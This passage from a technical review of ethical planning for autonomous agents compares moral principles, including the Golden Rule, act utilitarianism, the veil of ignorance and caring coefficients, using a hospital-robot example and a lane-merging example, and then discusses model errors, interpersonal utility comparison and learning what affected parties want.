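| Golden Rule | 2 | Detour | Detour |
| Golden Rule | 4 or more | Both | Corridor |

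With zero tolerance, act utilitarianism permits only the corridor. The robot would still choose the corridor with a higher tolerance because of its task value, so the price of morality is 0. A bears the whole loss. The Golden Rule with a tolerance of 2 forbids the corridor because A would lose 4, and the price of morality is 3.

Neither principle looks right in every variation of the example. If B stood to gain 50, the Golden Rule would still require the detour. If instead the corridor held ten patients who would each lose 2, and nobody would gain, the same rule would let the robot through, because no single patient would lose more than the tolerance. Act utilitarianism gets both cases right. But if the detour were closed and passing through the corridor harmed everyone in it, a planner using act utilitarianism would still return a policy, because the principle accepts the highest available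 total, however bad it is.

A tolerance of 2 also protects A more firmly under the Golden Rule than as a limit on A's expected loss over the whole policy. That limit let the robot use the corridor half the time by choosing at random, but the Golden Rule forbids the corridor altogether. This protection doesn't cover uncertainty about what will happen in the world. When the robot is unsure whether A is asleep and may not wake A anyway, the expected loss of 1.6 is within the tolerance, so the robot may use the corridor every time.

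### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls proposed that people would choose fair principles for their society if they didn't know what position they would occupy in it. Nashed and colleagues turn this "veil of ignorance" into a limit on inequality between the planner and the other members:

$$\rho_{\mathcal V}(\pi)=\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal M}\bigwedge_{s}\bigwedge_{s_i}\Bigl[s\sim s_i\Rightarrow|V^\pi(s)-V_i(s_i)|\le\tau\Bigr]$$

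The veil $\mathcal V$ is a set of state features to ignore. The relation $s\sim s_i$ holds if the two states are identical in every feature outside the veil. If the designer includes the lane in the veil, a car with the right of way and a car waiting to merge count as equivalent when all their other features match. Their values must then be within $\tau$ of each other.

The principle needs no impact or correspondence functions, but it can only compare parties described by the same features, such as two cars. A delivery robot's state has no entry for pain or tiredness, so the principle can't be applied to the patients.

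The formula also departs from Rawls, who was concerned with how people would choose, because it concerns only the gap between two values. It does not include any prediction of how the planner's actions affect anyone else, and the other values $V_i$ are fixed inputs. In this model, a planner that is better off than the others can close the gap only by making itself worse off.

### Merging two lanes into one

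The test domain is a road where construction closes a lane. A car's state records whether it is moving, which lane it is in, its position in the queue and how many cars have yet to merge from each lane. A car with the right of way can merge or let a car from the other lane go first. Every car loses 1 for each time step before it reaches the single lane. The transition function favours one lane over the other and moving lanes over stationary ones.

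Nashed and colleagues studied a small version with up to two cars in each lane. With no moral principle, the car always continues. The table gives the tolerances that produce each kind of policy. "Mixed" means the car allows in some states and continues in others.

| Principle | No policy | Always allow | Mixed | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
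| Golden Rule | Never | Never | 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with extra accident risk | 0 to 0.50 | Never | Never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil over lane | 0 to 1.69 | Never | Never | 1.69 and above |
| Veil over moving or stationary | 0 to 1.50 | Never | Never | 1.50 and above |
| Veil over both | 0 to 1.78 | Never | Never | 1.78 and above |

Under strict act utilitarianism, the car always gives way, partly because the moral community consists of the other vehicles, so the total leaves out the time that the planner's own car loses. Utilitarians normally count everyone, including the person deciding, and counting the car's own passengers would strengthen the case for continuing. Nashed and colleagues warn that such policies may be unsuitable for deployment because nothing limits the price of morality.

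The Golden Rule is much more permissive. Even at a tolerance of zero, each state has some action that leaves no other car in a worse position, and from 0.48 upwards the rule has no effect on the driving. The two tolerances aren't directly comparable, because the Golden Rule's limits each car's loss while the other limits a total over the community. But dividing 3.80 by the four members of the community gives 0.95 each, about twice the level at which the Golden Rule stops having an effect. The only policy that both principles can produce is the one that always continues, so a developer can't make one principle match the other by adjusting its tolerance.

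In the version with extra accident risk, the planner returns no policy rather than an unsafe one at a tolerance of 0.49. At 0.50, it returns the amoral policy, and the car drives as if it had no moral principle. A developer who raised the tolerance slightly to get the system working would lose all the protection at once.

### Why the veil never changes the driving

In all three veil rows, there is no policy below some tolerance, and above it the car always continues. No deterministic result falls between these two outcomes. The form of linear program that Nashed and colleagues use for this principle causes this pattern.

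Because the veil principle refers to values, they put it into the primal form, whose unknowns are values instead of occupancies:

$$\min_{V}\ \sum_s d(s)V_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_s\ge\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{s'}\bigr]\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The program finds the smallest values $V_s$ that are at least as large as the value of every action available in state $s$. When every state has equal weight in the sum being minimized, the unique solution is the optimal value function $V^*$, as Van Roy (2025) notes in *Linear Programming*.

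So the constraints bound values from below. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows this by repeatedly applying the Bellman update to any numbers that satisfy the constraints. The numbers never increase, and they converge to $V^*$, so they must have started at or above it. No policy can have a value above $V^*$, so, as *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, $V^*$ is the only value function of an actual policy that satisfies the constraints. In the dual form, however, every feasible set of occupancies belongs to some policy.

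For example, a car with the right of way might have a value of −2 if it continues and −3 if it lets another car in, while a matching car in the other lane has a value of −4 and the tolerance is 1. Letting the other car in satisfies the principle, since −3 is within 1 of −4. But the program requires $V_s\ge-2$ because continuing is available, and the veil requires $V_s\le-3$. No number meets both conditions, so the solver reports that no moral policy exists, even though letting the other car in is one.

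This also explains the thresholds in the table. The other cars have the same model as the planner, and their values come from the amoral policy, so each $V_i$ is $V^*$. If the amoral values of any two matching states differ by more than $\tau$, the better one exceeds its upper limit and the program has no solution. Otherwise, $V^*$ already satisfies the veil, and the solver returns it. The threshold is therefore the largest gap in $V^*$ between matching states. Being in the wrong lane can lower a car's value by up to 1.69 units, being stationary by up to 1.50, and the two together by up to 1.78. These gaps are useful measurements of how unequal the road is, but the principle never influences how the car drives.

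The program could fail in the opposite direction if members' values come from other models. Suppose the car's best achievable value is −3 and a matching member has a value of −1. With a tolerance of 1, $V_s$ must be at least −2. The solver can raise $V_s$ to meet this requirement because the constraints themselves set no upper limit. It would then report a solution even though no policy has that value.

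Nashed and colleagues mention that the veil solutions can also be used to generate random policies. But a policy that sometimes takes a worse action has a lower value than the one the solver checked, so it would need a separate check against the tolerance.

A developer could apply the veil to the policy's average value over starting states, which is linear in the occupancies, although this would protect only the average. It would fix the mathematical problem but not the problem with the fixed values $V_i$. A car that let others merge and a car that idled at the roadside would comply equally well if both arrived equally late, because the fortunate car's loss counts toward compliance whether or not anybody gains from it.

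### Caring coefficients

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also gives other parties their own value functions, but adds these to the reward of a learning agent. In the basic version, the agent finishes its task before the others act. When it reaches a final state, it receives a bonus or penalty based on how good that state is for them, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". At a coefficient of 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and larger coefficients make it more considerate. Because the penalty comes only at the end, the agent may have a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish.

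Coefficients can differ from person to person. In an example from *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), an agent, Alice and Bob each want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that doesn't care about Alice walks through her garden. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, it walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it puts up a fence, losing 50 points and forcing Bob to take the longer path too.

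In the hospital example, with the same coefficient $\alpha$ for both patients and no discounting, the corridor is worth $10+\alpha(-4+5)=10+\alpha$ and the detour is worth 7. The robot uses the corridor however much weight $\alpha$ gives the patients, which agrees with act utilitarianism. Alamdari and colleagues also define a version that counts only the worst-off party, inspired by the "maximin" rule associated with Rawls. Under this version, if both patients start at 0, the corridor is worth $10-4\alpha$, so the robot takes the detour when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.75.

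The worst-off version depends on how people end up, not on how much they change. Suppose B is in severe pain and starts at −10. The corridor leaves A at −4 and B at −5, while the detour leaves A at 0 and B at −10. The worst-off patient is at −5 with the corridor and −10 with the detour, so the robot uses the corridor. The Golden Rule would still forbid the corridor, because it counts A's loss of 4 but not B's much greater need. The worst-off version is therefore closer to Rawls than the veil formula is.

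A third version gives no credit for improving anyone's position relative to the start, so that the agent avoids harm without being rewarded for helping. Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy under this version might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. The good can offset the harm only if both count in the same value function, so if each patient has a separate one, helping B can't make up for waking A. Caring coefficients also mix ethics into the reward, which has the usual weakness that a valuable enough delivery will always justify waking A.

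### What it takes to name everyone

Nashed and colleagues claim three advantages for explicit communities. Developers are less likely to forget a person or a class of people if they have to write a model for each one. The models can differ, so the verdicts can fit individuals. Listing everybody can also expose hidden assumptions.

The worry about forgetting people is reasonable. In their comparison with fairness research, Nashed and colleagues observe that most fairness measures represent only the person being judged, and rarely others affected, such as the family of someone eligible for parole. But the software doesn't require developers to list the construction workers, and the researchers themselves left them out. The lane-merging tests also used the same model for every car. Nobody has reported a direct test of the claim, such as a study like the earlier one with seven developers that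 counts the stakeholders they overlook.

An explicit community is more clearly useful after something goes wrong, because an investigator can inspect the impact function to see whether the system's model predicted the harm. Nashed and colleagues connect this to legal liability, which often depends on what somebody knew or intended. The Golden Rule checks each member separately, so a hospital can add a third patient without changing the limits that protect A and B. Under act utilitarianism, all members count toward one sum, and a new member with a large stake can reverse the verdict for everyone else.

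The first difficulty is modelling. Besides states and values for each member, the developer has to supply the impact and correspondence functions, and the results depend heavily on their accuracy. In the largest lane-merging problem, a car's features combine to give $2\times2\times7\times8\times8=1{,}792$ states. An impact function written out in full would need a number for each combination of two planner states and two member states, or about 10 trillion entries per member. The developer therefore has to write it as a rule, such as "cars behind move up one place", but human reactions to a robot rarely follow rules that simple.

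Each of these functions covers only the planner and one other member, so the effect on A can't depend directly on what B is doing. For example, if A wakes only when B calls out to the robot, the designer has to record B's behaviour in the planner's own state or use an average.

Computation is the other cost. For the Golden Rule, the number of operations is at most roughly

$$3\,|A|\,|\mathcal M|\,|S|^2\,|S_i|^2,$$

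where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|\mathcal M|$ the number of modelled members, and $|S|$ and $|S_i|$ the sizes of the planner's and a typical member's state spaces. The bound for act utilitarianism has one more factor of $|A|$. Adding a member increases the work only in proportion, but adding one yes-or-no feature to everybody's state doubles both state spaces and multiplies the work by 16.

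Nashed and colleagues timed problems with up to 14 agents, each with over 1,700 states. At that size, the upper bound for the Golden Rule is about 870 trillion operations, compared with about 135 million for the veil of ignorance with one veiled feature. The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism ran much faster than their bounds suggest, because most transitions have zero probability and the program can skip them. Both took about the same time, and the veil of ignorance took much less. With four members and about 100 states each, the planner produced a policy in under a second.

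Joint planning for 14 such agents could require a state for every combination of their individual states, up to $1{,}792^{14}$, or more than $10^{45}$. Separate models avoid this growth. Checking the principles often takes longer than solving for the policy afterwards.

A developer who still needs to save time can use cruder models or a smaller moral community, though Nashed and colleagues warn that either may make the planner perform worse. Leaving someone out is the simpler change. In the hospital, removing A from the list would be enough for the Golden Rule to permit the corridor at any tolerance, because the only patient left in the model gains from it.

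## How errors in the model of other people change the verdict

If patient A is missing from the designer's model of the patients, the hospital robot can wake A on every delivery and still satisfy the Golden Rule, because the solver checks the principle only against that model. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether automated systems that share out power, water or road space are fair given the burdens people actually bear, or only given the designer's model of those burdens. Even when the model includes everyone affected, a plan can pass the moral check and still treat people unfairly if the model misrepresents how it affects them.

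### Removing what the planner knows about others

Nashed and colleagues tested how much their lane-merging planner depends on its model of other cars. In an ablation study, they replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uninformative versions. These versions treat every position of another car, or every effect on it, as equally likely.

| Principle | Uninformative part | No policy | Mixed | Always continue |
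|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Impact | Never | Never | 0 and above |
| Act utilitarianism | Correspondence | Never | 0 to 23.43 | 23.43 and above |
| Act utilitarianism | Both | Never | Never | 0 and above |
| Golden Rule | Impact | Never | Never | 0 and above |
| Golden Rule | Correspondence | 0 to 60 | Never | 60 and above |
| Golden Rule | Both | Never | Never | 0 and above |

"Always continue" is what the car does with no moral principle at all. Without informative impact functions, both principles produced it at every tolerance, including zero. The reason is visible in the formula for a member's future expected value. If every outcome for car $i$ is equally likely whatever the planner does, the formula reduces to

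$$\check V_i^{a}(s)=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s_i'}V_i(s_i').$$

The action $a$ no longer appears on the right-hand side. Under act utilitarianism, every action therefore ties for the best total, and the planner chooses by its own travel time. Under the Golden Rule, every action in a given state causes the same predicted loss, so the rule permits all of them or none.

In the hospital example, being asleep is worth 4 to A and being awake is worth 0. An uninformative impact function predicts a value of 2 on either route, a loss of 2. With a tolerance of 2, the Golden Rule permits both routes and the robot takes the corridor, although with an accurate model the rule would have required the detour. With a tolerance of 1, the rule permits neither route, so there is no policy. Because the predicted loss is the same on both routes, no tolerance makes the robot choose the detour.

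When the solver returns the amoral policy, its output doesn't indicate a problem. The system is realizable, and the price of morality is zero. A developer could easily find that zero reassuring, since it normally means that the best way to do the task is also morally acceptable.

With uninformative correspondence functions, the planner assumes that each of the other cars could be anywhere, even where its own car is, so it counts harm to cars in places where there are none. Under the Golden Rule, it then finds no acceptable policy at tolerances below 60, and from 60 upwards the rule excludes nothing. With accurate functions, it finds an acceptable policy at a tolerance of zero, and the rule stops affecting the driving at 0.48.

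A loss of 60 is hard to believe on a road with at most four cars, each of which loses 1 per time step. An expected loss can't exceed the gap between a car's best and worst states, so some car would have to face at least 60 extra steps of waiting. Perhaps the uninformative function gave every state the same number without making them add up to 1. Each loss would then be a sum over all 72 states instead of an average, and 60 would mean about 0.83 per state. On either scale, there would be no policy below the threshold and amoral driving above it.

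Act utilitarianism fails less visibly with uninformative correspondence functions. At zero tolerance, the accurate planner always gives way, while the ablated planner gives way in some states and continues in others. Someone who saw the car give way would have little reason to suspect a fault.

The same kind of ignorance that leads to overestimating harm on the road leads to underestimating it on the hospital ward. If the hospital robot treats A as equally likely to be asleep or awake, A's expected loss from the corridor falls from 4 to 2, and the corridor becomes permissible under a tolerance of 2.

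The ablation doesn't establish how accurate the functions need to be, because nobody would deploy ones this bad. In their comparison with fairness research, Nashed and colleagues describe a more useful test, which runs a policy under many transition functions, or "possible worlds". A developer could vary the impact function in the same way. If passing wakes A with probability $w$, A's expected loss is $4w$, so a tolerance of 2 permits the corridor as long as $w$ is at most 0.5. An error in $w$ changes the route only if it crosses that threshold, as when 0.55 is mistaken for 0.45.

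### Values copied from the planner

The lane-merging planner also needs a measure of how good each situation is for the other drivers. Nashed and colleagues assume these drivers share the planner's goal, so they reuse the planner's state space and the value function of its amoral policy.

This is reasonable for a first experiment, but it misdescribes anyone who wants something else. A van that has stopped to unload doesn't want to merge, but the model counts it as losing one unit per step, so the planner may hold up other traffic to let it in. The copied values also imply that every driver would continue whenever possible. A driver who likes to let others in will wait longer than the model predicts.

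The planner can miss harm that builds up, because these values are fixed and it traces its effect on others through only one transition. Suppose waking A once does 4 units of harm, but waking A three nights in a row causes confusion that lasts for weeks. If the model has a single "awake" state, the third disturbance counts the same as the first. A designer could add a state for each number of broken nights, but the value of "woken twice" would still depend on whether the robot plans to come back the next day, and the designer must set that value before the robot has a plan.

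Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution over each person's possible value functions, and the agent can use either the average or the worst case. If the robot assigns a 90% probability to A being deaf and losing nothing, A's average loss in the corridor is 0.4. The worst-case version uses whichever possible value function gives the lowest value, so it counts the full loss of 4, even if the chance that A can hear is one in a million. Both versions still require somebody to include the right value function among the possibilities.

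### The corridor with different patients

The table shows which small changes to the two patients affect each of three planners: one using the Golden Rule with a tolerance of 2, one using act utilitarianism with a tolerance of 0, and one with a simple ban on the occupied corridor.

| Change to the model | A's change in the corridor | B's change in the corridor | Golden Rule | Act utilitarianism | Ban |
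|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | +5 | Detour | Corridor | Detour |
| A is deaf | 0 | +5 | Corridor | Corridor | Detour |
| A's values halved | −2 | +5 | Corridor | Corridor | Detour |
| B's values halved | −4 | +2.5 | Detour | Detour | Detour |

If A is deaf and sleeps through the robot's visit, both community-based principles permit the robot to use the corridor. The ban still requires the detour, because it depends only on whether someone is resting there. The detour loses 3 units of task value and B's gain of 5 without benefiting A.

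The ban does better than the two principles when the patient record is wrong. If the record lists A as deaf but A can hear, the robot wakes A on every trip yet still satisfies both principles. Modeling the uncertainty helps less than one might expect, because the Golden Rule still permits the corridor if there is an even chance that A can hear.

### What one unit means for two people

A nurse can check whether A is deaf, but it's much less clear how anyone could check whether B's gain is 5 or 2.5. Multiplying all of one person's values by a positive number doesn't change that person's choices, so on either scale B prefers early treatment to waiting and would accept the same gambles to get it. But act utilitarianism switches from the corridor to the detour once B's scale falls below 80% of its original size, where $-4+5\times0.8=0$.

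Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who complained in 1957 that we seem to have no "outside thing" with which to measure two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines define such a thing. Let $\varphi_t(x)$ be situation $x$ with $t$ more units of some good. The good serves as a unit for a person's utility $u$ if

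$$u(\varphi_t(x))=u(x)+t$$

wherever the addition is feasible. Two people's utilities are comparable if the same good serves as a unit for both.

On the merging road, time is nearly a common unit for comparing the cars' values, because each step of waiting lowers every car's value by one unit. The planner can add up these values only because the designers decided that a minute matters equally to everyone.

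The hospital could compare the patients' preferences in several units. Suppose A would pay €20 to stay asleep and B would pay €60 for early medicine. Measured in money, the corridor is better by €40. Suppose also that A would lose four hours of rest if the corridor were used, and that B would give up three hours of rest to get the medicine early. Measured in rest, the detour is better by one hour. The patients want the same things in both calculations. Caradonna and Raines find that different units generally lead to different utilitarian rankings, so choosing a unit requires further economic or moral considerations. Money is a doubtful choice, since rich patients can offer more of it. Caradonna and Raines note that the economist Paul Samuelson called adding up money-based utilities a "perversion".

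Some rules need less comparison than others. Hall and colleagues match each rule to the information it requires:

- **A sum** needs comparable differences, so that one unit lost by A equals one unit gained by B.
- **A worst-off rule** needs to know who is worse off, but not by how much.
- **A Nash product**, which multiplies people's gains over a common benchmark outcome, needs no common scale.

If the Golden Rule applies one tolerance to everybody, it also needs to measure everybody's values in a common unit. As the table shows, halving A's values brings A's loss within the tolerance, although nothing about A's sleep has changed.

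In the hospital example, a Nash product multiplies the two patients' gains over a benchmark, here a failed night that leaves each patient at −1. The corridor scores $(0+1)(5+1)=6$ and the detour scores $(4+1)(0+1)=5$. Halving all of B's values, including the benchmark, gives 3 and 2.5, so the corridor still scores higher. But if the failed night leaves B at −5 on the original scale, the scores are 10 and 25, and the detour scores higher. The designer no longer has to compare the patients' scales, but has to choose a benchmark, and that choice can decide the result.

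Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, warn that engineers often assume full comparability without noticing, by adding up costs. They link this to very long waits for ride-hailing in remote areas, discrimination against certain types of train when operators reschedule services, and worse energy poverty.

### What normalising does

Normalising each person's values by dividing them by their range removes the effect of halving B's values, but it also removes the information that B gains more than A loses. Each patient has only two states, so A's loss and B's gain both become 1, and the corridor and the detour tie at zero.

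The verdict then depends on states that neither route can lead to. Suppose the designer adds "in intensive care" to B's model, with a value of −5. The range of B's values grows from 5 to 10, so early treatment counts as a gain of only 0.5. The corridor's total falls to −0.5, and act utilitarianism requires the detour.

Hall and colleagues give a similar example with costs instead of values. Option $x$ has costs of 2 and 4 for two people, option $y$ has costs of 4 and 2, and option $z$ has costs of 3 and 3. When each person's costs are divided by their range, $x$ and $y$ tie. If the costs of $z$ change to 1 and 8, $x$ wins, although the costs of $x$ and $y$ are the same as before. Hall and colleagues object that anyone who can alter an irrelevant option can manipulate the choice between the others.

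Nashed and colleagues pair normalised values with a relative tolerance between 0 and 1, which has the same weakness. A fuller description of a person can weaken that person's protection. Suppose the Golden Rule lets nobody lose more than half of their range. In the corridor, A loses 4 out of a range of 4, so the rule forbids it. If a developer adds "in severe pain" to A's model at −6, the range grows to 10. A still loses 4, but the rule now permits the corridor.

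### Leaving someone out

Omitting a person has the same effect as including them with a value function that never changes. If A's value were 4 in every state, A would add 4 to each route's total under act utilitarianism and never lose anything under the Golden Rule. A planner can therefore formally include people without their affecting its decisions. In their comparison with fairness research, Nashed and colleagues make the related point that adding an attribute such as race to the state has no effect on the planner's reasoning unless it also changes the rewards or the transition probabilities.

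The ethical principle determines which omissions change the verdict. Leaving out B doesn't change the verdict under the Golden Rule, which already forbids the corridor because of A. Under act utilitarianism, leaving out B switches the robot to the detour, because A, the only remaining patient, loses 4.

A duty to tell the truth protects only those who can communicate, and a self-driving car's rules can similarly leave out cyclists and wildlife. Alamdari and colleagues go further than most in wanting agents to consider their effects on the climate and waterways. But a river can't correct a bad description of its interests, so its value function would depend entirely on the person who wrote it.

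A designer can also include someone in the model but omit most of what matters to them. Nashed and colleagues describe an automated meal planner that optimises nutrition but may ignore the user's allergies, religion, tastes, budget and cooking equipment. It may also leave out other people, such as the children who will share the meal and the workers who supply the ingredients. The algorithm can find the best menu in its model and still recommend something the user can't eat.

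A more accurate model doesn't always help. In the power plant example, the true probability of a shortage may be higher in one neighbourhood because the authorities have neglected its infrastructure, possibly along racial lines. A planner with the correct probability might cut off that neighbourhood or raise prices to balance the network. Nashed and colleagues point out that this action could be optimal in both the model and the real application. The model leaves out the reason the probability is high, since the task doesn't require it.

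### Approximations made before any code

Engineers already know how to study some kinds of error. If a solver returns a policy within 1% of the best task value, it's clear what the 1% measures, and there may be a proof that the error can't be larger. Nashed and colleagues contrast this with the approximations designers make when they decide what to model. There are no standards or guarantees for these approximations, and developers rarely explain them to users. If the designer forgot to include A in the model, an error bound on the solver wouldn't show it.

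One argument is that simplifying an ethical model doesn't make the problem simpler. People who judge the result can see everything the designer left out, so each simplification is an approximation with an expected loss.

Published work is little help in estimating that loss. In their comparison with fairness research, Nashed and colleagues call the choice of state features a "dark art". Papers often list the relevant variables without justifying them, and much of the ethical planning literature uses them as placeholders to demonstrate a rule. Nashed and colleagues also ask whether designers reuse parts of a model from one application in another, which nobody seems to have studied.

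### More people or a longer view

There is a possible excuse for leaving people out, which is that computation is limited. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, formalise it as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth $b$ is the number of separately represented parties plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With a computing budget $B$, a plan is affordable if

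$$\alpha b+\beta bH^{p}\le B,\qquad p\ge1,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the costs of storing the model and simulating it. If four parties all influence one another, there are six pairs and $b=10$. With eight parties, there are 28 pairs and $b=36$. If $p=1$ and storage costs almost nothing, a budget that allows 36 steps for four parties allows only 10 for eight.

Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector too. A sanction reduces polarisation at once but causes resentment, which fades by 5% per step and spreads through the sanctioned person's contacts. Higher scores are better:

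| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector without foreseeing the backlash, which leads to a long-run loss of about 0.322. A planner that groups the connector with the extremists has the same loss however far ahead it looks, because it must treat everyone in a group alike and so can't spare the connector.

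This example understates the harm of leaving people out. Kanwal and colleagues' planner merges people into groups but still includes everyone's welfare in its score, so the 0.322 measures only the harm of treating different people alike. If the designer had also left the connector out of the score, it would not have penalized plans that harmed them directly.

The lane-merging planner models many cars but only one step of its effect on each. Its moral community includes only motorists, and computing time doesn't explain that limit, since the small version ran in under a second and one more member would have added little. The harder task is finding out what the construction workers want and how the car affects them. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the planner already knows everyone's welfare function and how influence spreads, so their formula leaves out that work.

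### Documentation and consultation

Nashed and colleagues accept approximate ethical frameworks, and even implicit moral communities, if developers clearly state the frameworks' assumptions and shortcomings. For small problems, they suggest starting with as complete a model as possible and then solving smaller versions of it, so that others could criticize each simplification. The hospital could publish how the robot's route changes when the model leaves out A. Most problems are too large for this, so developers would have to describe their simplifications in writing, ideally to a standard like those for consumer products.

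Developers can document only the omissions they have noticed, so Nashed and colleagues also propose a catalogue of the variables that designers most often leave out. Researchers could check whether these tend to represent social status, indirect effects or things that are hard to measure, and designers could look for the same gaps in their own models.

To find people missing from the model, the paper recommends relying on members of the affected communities and holding stakeholder meetings, perhaps led by social scientists. According to the paper, crowdsourcing probably can't replace this. The Moral Machine, an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, isn't specific enough for a developer to learn what the people beside a particular road need.

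Consulting affected people would probably catch some of the more obvious mistakes. A patient can tell the developer that she is deaf, and a cyclist can ask why the model contains only cars. But neither can say how much their gain should count against someone else's loss. In their comparison with fairness research, Nashed and colleagues add that developers have essentially no systematic way to predict how a change to the model will affect stakeholders. Simulation can catch some errors, but they consider it nearly impossible to uncover a decision model's shortcomings without running the system in the real world, where a mistake can hurt the people the system was supposed to protect.

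## Learning what affected parties want

Patients can correct a designer's model, but the designer still sets the numbers in it. Some researchers have the machine estimate those numbers from people's answers, demonstrations or choices. These methods differ in whose wishes they estimate, so a hospital robot could learn everything its owner wants without learning that patient A wants to sleep.

### Asking a companion

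*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) assumes that there is one true ethical utility function and treats it as part of the hidden state in a partially observable MDP. In such a model, the agent receives only clues about the current state and acts on the probabilities of the possible states.

The first example, "Cake or Death", comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong act is worth 0.

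| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Bake at once | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

The agent therefore asks what the affected parties want. Armstrong had studied agents that maximise an average of the candidate utility functions and update this average as they learn. Such an agent can have a reason to avoid learning the answer, because the new average may lead it to decisions that score badly on the old one. In the version by Abel and colleagues, the objective stays the same and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so if asking carries no penalty, the answer can't lower the agent's expected utility.

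The result still depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for asking were above 0.5, this agent would kill three people without asking, because wrongful killing is worth 0 rather than a large negative number. If wrongful killing were worth −3, killing at once would be worth 0 on average, and the agent would ask as long as the penalty for asking was below 1.5. Abel and colleagues argue that their agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it avoids ways of learning that carry very large penalties. But it would avoid the experiments for this reason only if the designer had already given them a large penalty.

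In Abel and colleagues' second example, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room. The short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7, and the long route gives the object a 0.05 chance of burning. The robot can ask its owner whether she cares more about the object or the robot, but asking lowers its reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that it should ask. By their published values, though, with even odds on her preference and no discounting, asking is worth 5.6 and taking the long route without asking is worth 5.7. The long route's value leaves out their penalty of 10 for a burnt object. With the penalty included and their other values unchanged, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking is worth 5.35, so asking is better by only 0.15.

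In both examples, the agent learns from an adviser. The companion decides whether killing is ethical, and the three potential victims have no say. Killing them can be the morally right policy in this system by Knoks and Slavkovik's test. Abel and colleagues list the choice of teacher as an open problem. They suggest either making one person responsible for teaching the agent or having the agent learn everybody's preferences and maximise some combination of them.

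### Copying what a demonstrator avoids

People often find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to describe it. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. The Pac-Man player that avoids eating ghosts is based on this method.

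In the ordinary game, the player receives 10 points for a dot, 200 for a ghost and 500 for winning, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm learned a reward function with a heavy penalty for eating ghosts. Over 100 games, a policy trained on the learned rewards averaged 1,268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game. A policy trained on the ordinary rewards averaged 1,675.86 points.

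The component that switches between the two policies, called the orchestrator, learns from a mixture of both kinds of reward:

$$\lambda\,\bigl[r^C+\gamma V^C(s')\bigr]+(1-\lambda)\,\bigl[r^R+\gamma V^R(s')\bigr]$$

Here $C$ marks the rewards and values learned from the demonstrations, $R$ marks those of the ordinary game, and the designer chooses $\lambda$. The player ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. For moderate values, the orchestrator used the point-scoring policy until ghosts became edible and then switched to the cautious one. The main reason for keeping the two policies separate was that anyone watching could see which one was in control.

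Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a policy rather than collecting them from people. The policy lost 1,000 points for each ghost it ate, and they made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule a designer has already written down. With human demonstrators, the method would learn what they avoid, and the ghosts' interests would count only as far as the demonstrators cared about them.

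### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

The considerate agents of Alamdari and colleagues do represent the affected parties' interests. In the basic version, the agent's reward is

$$r'(s,a,s')=\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')\quad\text{if } s' \text{ is final},$$

and just $\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')$ otherwise. The agent's own reward is $r_1$, the $\alpha$s are the caring coefficients, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ describes how well things will go for the others.

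A second version lets everyone act at once and adds a share of the others' rewards at every step. Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a grid world where, to make a box, two agents each need a hammer, some wood and the only key to a factory. Each agent loses 1 per step, and the second agent loses a further 100 if it never gets the key. The second agent follows a fixed policy, and $\alpha_1=1$.

| Coefficient $\alpha_2$ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
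|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

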